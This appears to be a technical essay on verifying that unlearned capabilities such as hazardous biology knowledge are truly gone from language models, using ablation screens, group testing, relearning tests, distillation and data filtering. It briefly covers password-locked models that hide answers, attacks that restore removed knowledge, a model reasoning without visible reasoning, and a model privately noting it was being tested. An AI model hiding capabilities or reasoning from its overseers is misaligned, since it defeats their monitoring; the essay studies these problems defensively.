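| 5% (about 7 heads) | 4,888 | about 129,000 |
| 20% (about 29 heads) | 300 | 2,004 |
| 50% (72 heads) | 43 | 121 |

A test rules out triples only if the ability survives it. If half the heads are off, the ability will probably fail in all 121 tests, and the researcher will learn almost nothing about which triples matter. With 5% of the heads off, more of the tests should be informative, but covering every triple takes about a quarter as many tests as an exhaustive screen.

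### Shrinking a removal that works

Once a researcher has found some large set whose removal abolishes the ability, reducing it is cheap. Abasi, Bshouty and Mazzawi (2014), in *On Exact Learning Monotone DNF from Membership Queries*, give a method that works as follows when the minimal cut sets inside the large set have at most *r* parts:

1. Divide the removed parts into 2*r* groups.
2. Switch one group back on. If the ability stays gone, leave the group on. If the ability returns, switch the group off again.
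3. Do the same with each of the other groups. At most *r* groups will still be off at the end, so about half the parts or more are back on.
4. Divide the remaining parts into new groups and repeat, then test the last few parts one at a time.

This takes about 2*r* log₂(*n*/(2*r*)) + 2*r* tests for a starting set of *n* parts. With *r* = 5, that is about 49 tests for 144 parts and about 110 for 10,000 parts. Switching the parts back on one at a time would take 144 and 10,000 tests.

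The result is a minimal cut set, but it may not be the smallest one in the network. Finding every cut set is much harder. Abasi and colleagues quote a bound showing that some arrangements of 1,000 cut sets, each with up to five parts, take at least 3.2 million tests to map completely.

The method also assumes that once removing some parts eliminates the ability, removing more parts never brings it back. This assumption is false for GPT-2 small on the name task.

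If the starting set is too large, the search can also end on a head that many abilities depend on, which is useless for unlearning. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* identifies a few of these "universal heads". Removing one of them from Llama-3.1-8B lowered the mathematics scores by 81 points on average, the coding scores by 63 and the general scores by 38. A researcher who starts with every head off could end up with that one head. The test could exclude it by requiring other abilities to survive, but then a small removal could pass while a larger removal containing the same heads fails, and the method would no longer be reliable.

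### Estimating effects from pooled ablations

A pooled test gives more information if it measures the amount of damage instead of only whether the ability survived. The same Llama study treats each test as an equation,

*y* = *b* + Σ *aⱼxⱼ* + error

where *y* is the model's score, *b* is its normal score, *aⱼ* is 1 if head *j* is off and 0 if it is on, and *xⱼ* is the effect of removing that head. Ordinarily, 1,024 unknown effects would require at least 1,024 equations. If only a few heads matter, a method called the lasso can find them with fewer, because it favours solutions in which most effects are zero. The number of tests needed grows roughly as *k* log(*n*/*k*), where *k* is the number of heads that matter.

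In Llama-3.1-8B, 100 pooled tests, each with 2% of the heads turned off, identified five heads whose removal lowered the mathematics score by 48.4 points. This was about as much as removing the five heads found by testing all 1,024 separately. Removing five random heads lowered the score by 6 points on average. For rhyming, removing the heads found by the pooled method lowered the score by only 34.5 points, compared with 59.3 for those found by the five-round search.

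The figure of 100 tests doesn't include the tests needed to choose the settings. The researchers recommend trying 100, 200 and 300 tests, each with 1%, 2% and 5% of the heads switched off. Running all nine combinations separately would take 1,800 tests, more than testing every head once. The pooled method's choice of five heads was also unstable. With 100 tests, it found on average only a third of the five heads that single ablations ranked highest for mathematics, and with 300 tests it found just over half. Much of this instability came from heads that matter little, since two heads accounted for most of the damage.

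The equation adds up the effects of individual heads and treats every interaction as error, so backups are easy to miss. Suppose two heads fully back each other up, and removing both lowers the score by 60 points. If each head is off in a random 5% of tests, removing the first lowers the score by only 3 points on average, because the second is usually on. With three interchangeable heads, the average effect is 0.15 points, which would be too small to distinguish from noise.

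Hazardous knowledge was harder to locate than the other abilities. None of the methods found heads in Llama-3.1-8B whose removal greatly lowered the model's score on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. In two smaller Llama models, removing a single head lowered scores almost to the level of guessing on both WMDP and a general knowledge test with the same format. The researchers suggest that the head helps with multiple-choice knowledge questions in general. If WMDP had been the only test, the result would have looked like a loss of hazardous knowledge.

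Adding a term for every pair of components lets the formula include interactions. Erramilli tried this on an artificial system with 64 components, which has 64 single effects and 2,016 possible pair effects. Only four of these 2,080 effects were present, including one pair that mattered only in combination. With pair terms, 64 to 72 pooled tests were enough to identify the interacting pairs and predict new tests accurately. Without them, the formula could not represent a backup, and it explained less than half of the variance even with 256 tests.

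A researcher with access to the model's internal calculations can also measure how the gradient for one component changes as another component's activity changes. In Erramilli's artificial system, 12 to 24 of these measurements, combined with an ordinary gradient, were enough. But Erramilli designed the system so that behaviour near the normal state predicts the effects of larger changes. In the OR gate that Chen and colleagues built, small changes to the heads don't affect the output when both are on, so measurements near the normal state would not detect either head.

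### Interactions among three or more parts

Adding a term for every triple in GPT-2 small would mean estimating almost 500,000 unknowns. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) avoid listing every triple. They run the model with random sets of parts removed, train a collection of small decision trees to predict the results, and calculate the interactions from the trees. An earlier method, SPEX, needed about 20,000 runs to find interactions of up to five parts among 100, although there are 75 million possible sets of five. ProxySPEX reached the same accuracy with about a tenth as many runs.

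The saving depends on large interactions usually containing smaller ones. Butler and colleagues checked this on 20 examples from two tasks, judging the sentiment of film reviews and matching captions to pictures, where the parts were words or pieces of an image. When they left out one part at a time from the strongest interactions, more than 80% of the resulting sets were also among the strongest. Their method did worse on artificial data without this pattern.

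Three interchangeable backups fit the pattern better than one might expect, because each has a visible average effect even though removing it alone from the intact model does nothing. ProxySPEX's random tests remove each part half the time, so for any one backup, the other two are off in a quarter of the tests. Removing that backup then abolishes the ability. The pattern fails if the result depends on whether the number of removed parts is odd or even.

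Butler and colleagues studied Llama-3.1-8B three layers at a time. Three layers contain 96 heads, so removing half of them takes out 48, less than 5% of the heads in the model. Removing half of all the model's heads would probably ruin it. The sets of heads kept using ProxySPEX preserved more accuracy on history questions than sets chosen with a formula that added up the effects of individual heads. Interactions between heads in the same layer were stronger in later layers. However, a search within three layers can't find a backup in a distant layer.

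### Searching for a mask

Searching for masking means looking for an ablation that restores a suppressed ability. The ablation must remove the suppressors but leave the components that carry the ability in place.

Group testing has a similar problem. *Two Models of Nonadaptive Group Testing for Designing Screening Experiments* (2014) defines an inhibitor as an item that makes a test negative even when a positive item is present. In a network, the items in a test would be the components left on, the positive items the carriers, and the inhibitors the suppressors. According to *Non-Adaptive Group Testing with Inhibitors* (2014), the number of tests its method needs grows as *d* log *n*, where *d* is the number of positive items, if there are about as many inhibitors as positive items or fewer. If the number of inhibitors *r* is much larger than *d*, it grows as (*r*²/*d*) log *n*.

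Those results assume that one positive item is enough, while an ability may need several carriers at once. For that case, a simple calculation estimates how many random ablations are needed. It assumes that:

- each component is off with probability *p*, independently of the others;
- all *r* suppressors must be off for the ability to return;
- all *c* carriers must be on;
- removing any other component has no effect;
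- the test always detects the ability when it returns.

The chance that one test succeeds is

*q* = *p*ʳ(1 − *p*)ᶜ

and the number of tests for a 95% chance of at least one success is ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *q*), rounded up. With two suppressors, five carriers and 5% of the components off in each test, *q* is 0.0019 and the search takes 1,548 tests. A third suppressor raises this to about 31,000.

Setting *p* to *r*/(*r* + *c*) makes *q* largest. For two suppressors and five carriers, this is 2/7, and 196 tests give a 95% chance of covering one particular choice of them. Abasi and colleagues use the same proportion to construct random lists of tests that cover every possible choice of items to include and exclude. For GPT-2 small, about 2,100 tests at *p* = 2/7 would have a 95% chance of covering every possible choice of two suppressors and five carriers.

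If any one of the five carriers were enough, the search with 5% of components off would take 1,197 tests instead of 1,548. The best *p* would then be about 0.78, and the search would take six tests, each with more than three-quarters of the model switched off.

### Which assumption fails first

The assumption that removing other components has no effect is the most likely to fail first. At *p* = 2/7, an average test would switch off 41 of GPT-2 small's heads or 293 of Llama-3.1-8B's. The pooled experiments on Llama and Qwen models switched off only 1% to 5% of the heads in their chosen settings, because larger removals can damage the whole model and hide the effects of individual heads. So an ability that would return under a small ablation may stay hidden under a large one.

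In the formula, every component that the answer depends on counts as a carrier, including the universal heads. The number of carriers could easily be much larger than five. If an ability needed 26 heads, the size of the name circuit, the results would change as follows:

| Share of heads off | Tests with 5 carriers | Tests with 26 carriers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,548 | 4,546 |
| 1/14, the best value for 26 carriers | 850 | 4,031 |
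| 2/7, the best value for 5 carriers | 196 | about 231,000 |

A researcher who wrongly assumes five carriers and removes 2/7 of the heads will need more than a thousand times as many tests as planned. If the researcher removes 5% instead, the same mistake only triples the number. Since nobody knows the number of carriers in advance, it is safer to remove few enough heads that the model still does other tasks normally.

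The formula doesn't include the total number of components, so random ablation looks especially attractive for large models. Screening for two suppressors would take 1,548 tests in either GPT-2 small or Llama-3.1-8B, while testing every pair would take 10,296 in GPT-2 small and 523,776 in Llama. But 5% of Llama's heads is 51, compared with seven in GPT-2 small, so a random test in Llama is more likely to remove a head the model needs to produce the answer.

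Detection errors matter when a test suggests that the model can still answer. On 100 four-option questions, a model that guesses scores 25% on average. If its guesses were independent from one test to the next, one or two of 1,548 tests would reach about 40% by luck. A researcher should retest a score that high on new questions, then switch the removed heads back on one at a time to find the suppressors.

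There may also be far too many suppressors for this kind of search. Yang and colleagues found suppression among many individual neurons. If ten neurons all had to be off while five carriers stayed on, and each test removed 5% of neurons, the search would take about 40 trillion tests. In practice, removing some of the ten might restore part of the answer's probability, which a test that measures logits could detect before the answer itself returns. Removing something other than individual neurons can help even more. In the unlearned version of Llama-3-8B, removing a single direction from the model's internal activity restored much of its biology score, even though that direction may involve many neurons.

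## What a screen could certify and what it could not

A geneticist who has screened pairs of yeast genes can report that certain pairs showed no interaction under certain conditions, with an estimated error rate. A developer who has removed a capability from a network could make a similarly limited claim, for example that switching off any set of up to three attention heads does not bring the capability back on a given list of prompts. That claim is specific enough for someone else to check, but it falls well short of showing that the capability is gone.

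### A proposed procedure

Researchers have tried several of these steps separately, but the sequence as a whole is a proposal:

1. Fix the capability and its measure before running any tests. This includes the questions, the score that counts as lost, and other tasks that the model must still be able to do.
2. Choose the components and the method of ablation.
3. Plant known backups in a test model, and count how many of them the screen finds.
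4. In the original model, ablate the primary pathway.
5. With that pathway off, look for components that have become important.
6. Ablate pairs and larger sets of these components, along with a random sample of sets from the rest of the network.
7. Edit the model to remove the primary pathway and every backup found, then screen the edited model for removals that bring the capability back.
8. Run a relearning test, and compare the result with that of a model that never had the knowledge.
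9. Report a bound that states the components, the sizes of the sets, the prompts and the screen's detection rate.

Without step 3, an empty result could mean that the network has no backups or that the screen can't detect them. Researchers could plant backups by adapting a recent training method. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) trained small language models to store a chosen subject in a few designated heads and MLP neurons, by letting labelled text on that subject change only those weights. Researchers could designate two groups of parts instead of one and switch off either group at random during training on the subject, so that each group learns the subject on its own. They would then check that the model keeps its knowledge of the subject when either group is removed but loses it when both are. Three interchangeable groups would make a harder test, because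 conditional co-ablation would miss them.

If the screen finds all *k* planted backups, the lowest detection rate compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is 0.05^(1/*k*). Finding 20 out of 20 shows a detection rate of at least 86%, and showing at least 95% would take 59 out of 59. If a screen with an 86% detection rate then tests 10,000 random triples of GPT-2 small's heads and finds nothing, up to about 170 of the 487,344 triples could still abolish the ability. Because each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, the confidence in the combined figure is only about 90%. The figure also assumes that real backups are as easy to find as planted ones, which nobody can check directly.

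The screen also needs a negative control: running it on a network that can't have the ability would show how many hits to expect from noise. In 2009, researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. They had not corrected for the number of spots they tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) warns that many methods for explaining neural networks, including ones based on interventions, can also produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

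### Removals that restore an ability

Steps 4 to 6 look for removals that abolish the ability in the original model, while step 7 looks for removals that restore it in the edited one. Geneticists run a search similar to step 7 when they introduce more mutations into a mutant that can't grow and keep any colonies that grow again. They call a mutation that restores growth a suppressor, because it suppresses the original defect. For example, deleting *SNF3* restored some growth in yeast that lacked 21 sugar transporters. In a network, "suppressor" instead means whatever hides the ability.

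Unlearning can add a mask that isn't in the original model, so even a perfect screen of steps 4 to 6 would miss it. Deleting components instead of training the model avoids adding a mask, but it leaves the network's existing suppressors in place. For instance, GPT-2's negative name movers could hide whatever a weak backup still contributes.

A positive result is also stronger evidence in step 7 than in the earlier steps. Many removals lower a score by damaging the model, but damage is very unlikely to make a model write a correct and detailed laboratory procedure. If a removal restores such an answer, the knowledge was almost certainly still in the model. Multiple-choice questions give weaker evidence, since a damaged model can guess correctly.

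A negative result is weaker evidence, because the removals that disable a suppressor may also damage the components that carry the answer. Removals also can't strengthen a pathway that is too weak to produce the answer by itself. Measuring logits helps here because it can detect a partial recovery before the answer changes.

This kind of search is easier for geneticists. They can spread millions of mutant cells on a plate and wait for the few that can grow, whereas each ablation of a network needs its own run.

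### Models that never had the knowledge

An experiment with small models shows why matching the right outputs isn't enough. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another, which they call the oracle, on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's output probabilities on both languages until the two gave almost identical outputs. They also trained a model with random starting weights to copy the oracle in the same way.

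When Lee and colleagues trained all three models on Korean for up to 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned it quickly. The oracle and the model that had started from random weights learned it much more slowly, at about the same rate. The researchers found the same pattern in models that could multiply and divide before they learned to imitate an oracle trained only on addition and subtraction. The formerly bilingual model matched the behavioural definition of ideal unlearning about as closely as possible, yet it had kept something that made Korean easy to recover.

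These models would make good controls for step 7. If the bilingual model's Korean is only masked, some removal should bring part of it back, while no removal should do so in the model that started from random weights. If no removal restores any Korean in either model, the screen is too weak or the ability survived in a form that removals can't reveal.

A larger set of reference models is already public. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on unfiltered text and others on text from which they had removed documents related to biological threats. A developer could apply an unlearning method to the unfiltered model and use a filtered one as the reference.

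Lee and colleagues express the result of such a comparison as

robustness = (*P* − *P*ᵤ) / (*P*ₙ − *P*ᵤ)

where each *P* is the score on the removed ability after relearning. *P* belongs to the model under test, *P*ᵤ to a model with ordinary unlearning and *P*ₙ to the model trained on filtered data. If these scores are 36%, 60% and 30%, the robustness is 0.8. A value of 0 means no improvement over ordinary unlearning, and a value of 1 means that the model relearns no faster than one trained without the knowledge.

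The choice of reference can bias this comparison. O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training set, including some ordinary biology. An edited model that had kept its ordinary biology might relearn faster than the filtered model even if none of its hazardous knowledge had survived. A filter that is too loose causes the opposite error, because the reference model will have learned some of the hazardous material. Using both a strict and a loose reference would show how much the choice matters.

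The relearning test should also use separate facts for training and testing, as *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (2024) recommends. That article reports tests of three unlearning methods on four collections of facts. With every method, after the model was retrained on some of the facts, its accuracy on the others was well above half its original level.

A reader of the article objected that this test may be too strict, because perfect removal of everything about Harry Potter might leave a gap in the model's knowledge that a few facts would quickly fill. The author replied that someone misusing the model might be able to fill the gap too. Comparing the edited model with a reference model never trained on the subject helps, because the reference lacks the same facts. If the edited model learns the subject faster than the reference does, and their knowledge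 is otherwise the same, then the gap itself must hold information about what is missing.

### Objections to the screen

A screen of attention heads may give a different answer from a screen of neurons or learned features, and nobody knows in advance which division is right. Erramilli treats the choice of components as a hypothesis and suggests testing it by predicting the effects of new interventions at the strength that matters. In one such test, estimates from gradients explained 81.8% of the variance. Multiplying them all by a single fitted factor raised this to 96.0%, so most of the error was in their scale. An error that no simple correction removes would suggest that the screen needs different components or more interactions. The test can reveal a bad list of components, but passing it doesn't validate the list, because a good average fit can still hide a strong backup.

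The redundancy might also lie below the level of components, with the ability spread so thinly across the network that no short list of components accounts for it. The informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* offers some grounds for optimism. In it, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that individual neurons are already understandable parts. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, were easy to interpret. According to Cammarata, ordinary design improvements raised that share to 99 to 100%, with no change in size or training data.

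*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) describes related work by Goodfire in which removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations increased a language model's loss by only 2.9%. A screen would then have far fewer neurons to check for any given prompt. But neurons that are easy to understand can still duplicate each other, and some of the weak ones may matter only when stronger ones are missing. Testingthewaters also points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the findings apply to models whose designs are secret.

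If abolishing a capability takes dozens of removals, the model may lose its other abilities first, in which case losing the capability is not evidence of selective removal. Step 1 therefore includes other tasks that must survive. If every set that abolishes the capability also ruins those tasks, the developer should report that the screen found no selective removal. That result would still be useful, because it would suggest changing the components or abandoning removal.

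No knockout test can rule out that further training will build a new pathway. A developer can show at most that relearning takes as much data and computing as learning would in a model that never had the knowledge. Even that result can mislead, because a model could pass the relearning test with all its knowledge intact. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* considers such a model, which resists further training but still gives the hidden answers when a prompt contains a password. The screen in step 7 might detect this if some component blocks the answers until the password appears. If the password instead supplies a signal that the answer pathway needs, no removal would activate that pathway.

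Finally, geneticists mostly measure growth, while a capability takes many forms. O'Brien and colleagues found that choosing the longest answer scored 46% on WMDP's biology questions, well above chance. They therefore used two stricter versions of the test. One dropped questions that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. The other had 1,076 questions and scored each answer separately, without showing the model the options.

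Attacks that altered the filtered models' internal activity were surprisingly effective on the multiple-choice version of the test but failed on the version without options. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attacks taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice questions. A screen should therefore use several formats, including written answers, and count a capability as removed only if the model fails in all of them.

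No such test can detect some forms of a capability. A model may work out a missing fact by reasoning, or apply permitted knowledge to a forbidden purpose. In 2024, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* suggested that developers could catch much of this rediscovery of missing facts by monitoring models' written reasoning. That safeguard has since become less dependable. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

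### Methods that avoid the search

Distillation means training one model, the student, to copy the outputs of another, the teacher. If the student starts from random weights, it inherits none of the teacher's components, so a backup that has no effect on the teacher's outputs should not pass to the student, even if the developer never finds it.

Lee and colleagues tested this by applying one of three unlearning methods to a model and then distilling it into a fresh student network. The students relearned the lost ability much more slowly than their teachers, and some came close to a model trained on filtered data. The result depended on the quality of the unlearning. On arithmetic, a teacher that gave nearly equal probability to all answers on the forbidden problems had 80% accuracy on permitted problems and 1.3% on forbidden ones. A teacher unlearned with RMU had 62% and 6.8%, and its student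 was less resistant to relearning.

Training a fresh student is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. They change its weights θ to

(1 − α)θ + αβ*N*

where *N* is random noise, α sets the amount of damage and β sets the strength of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight keeps 40% of its value and gains a little noise. This damages primary and backup pathways alike. On the language and arithmetic tasks, the strongest setting resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60 to 80% of the computing. It required labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

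The method was less impressive on WMDP. It slowed relearning in Gemma-2-2B but lowered general knowledge scores by 4.88% on average, a trade-off similar to that of other methods. Lee and colleagues think the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training.

Michaud and colleagues tentatively found that pruning worked better than distillation for making small, specialised models. However, they wanted to keep one skill efficiently, while Lee and colleagues wanted to stop a removed skill from returning.

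Filtering the training data prevents the model from building most of the unwanted pathways. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models with 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this attack more than ten times as well as models protected after training. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's activity on harmful text. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

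But models trained on filtered data still answered dangerous questions well when O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, though none of the defences withstood an attack that combined such passages with further training.

Shilov and colleagues' method allows for the mistakes that filters make. In each layer of a 254-million-parameter model, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons for biology, then trained the model on Wikipedia as follows:

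- Articles labelled as biology changed only the reserved parts.
- For a tenth of the other articles, the reserved parts were off, so the rest of the model learned to work without them.
- The remaining articles, some of which contained unlabelled biology, could change everything.

After training, Shilov and colleagues set the reserved parts to zero. Under this scheme, only training on unlabelled text can build a backup elsewhere. To measure this effect, they trained a smaller model on stories in English and Spanish, reserved parts for Spanish, and left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. With the reserved parts off, the model did about as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. This percentage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

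Shilov and colleagues also measured how much training on an equal mix of biology and other text brought the Wikipedia models back to the biology performance of an unfiltered model:

| Method | Training steps to recover | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, after ordinary training | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
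| Removing the reserved parts | 350 | 92 million |

Removing the reserved parts therefore made relearning as hard as the stricter filter did, while the model kept more knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment. The method slowed training on general knowledge by about 6%. Some of the resistance to relearning may be due to slightly worse general performance. Shilov and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text, because the models were too small for a meaningful test of dangerous capabilities.

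For a model that a developer has yet to train, filtering, reserving parts of the network and distillation are better choices than ordinary unlearning followed by a screen, because they don't require a complete list of backups. Filtering and reserving parts both require the developer to decide before training what to remove. Distillation can come later, but it needs a great deal of computing. A screen is most useful when an existing model would take too much computing to distil or retrain, or when a developer wants to find out why an ability keeps coming back.

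### The distance to frontier models

It is uncertain whether anyone has run the whole sequence on a model that had supposedly unlearned a dangerous capability, since a company could have done so without publishing it. The closest published experiments cover separate steps. For example, researchers have used conditional co-ablation to search GPT-2 small for backups. Researchers have also tested an unlearned Llama model for a mask, but only by removing chosen directions from its activity, not by screening many components.

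Extending the screen to a frontier model would require a good list of components and enough knowledge of how they interact to avoid testing nearly every combination. Anthropic's interpretability team used to work mainly towards this kind of understanding, by breaking models into parts and describing how they interact. Lindsey explains that over the past year the team has shifted substantially towards research that can help with safety immediately or within about 18 months, partly because of a growing need to detect misbehaviour in current models and investigate its causes. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

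Two of the leading teams have moved away from the work that a frontier screen most depends on. Their decisions don't show that a full account of a network is impossible, and *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that researchers are still finding simpler and more faithful circuits.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that trains one copy of a model to describe the model's internal activity in words, and another to reconstruct that activity from the description. Anthropic used this on Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested but did not mention this in its output. The same tool might help a screen by revealing that an edited model still represents a forbidden subject. However, it describes the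 residual stream as a whole, so it would not show which components to remove.
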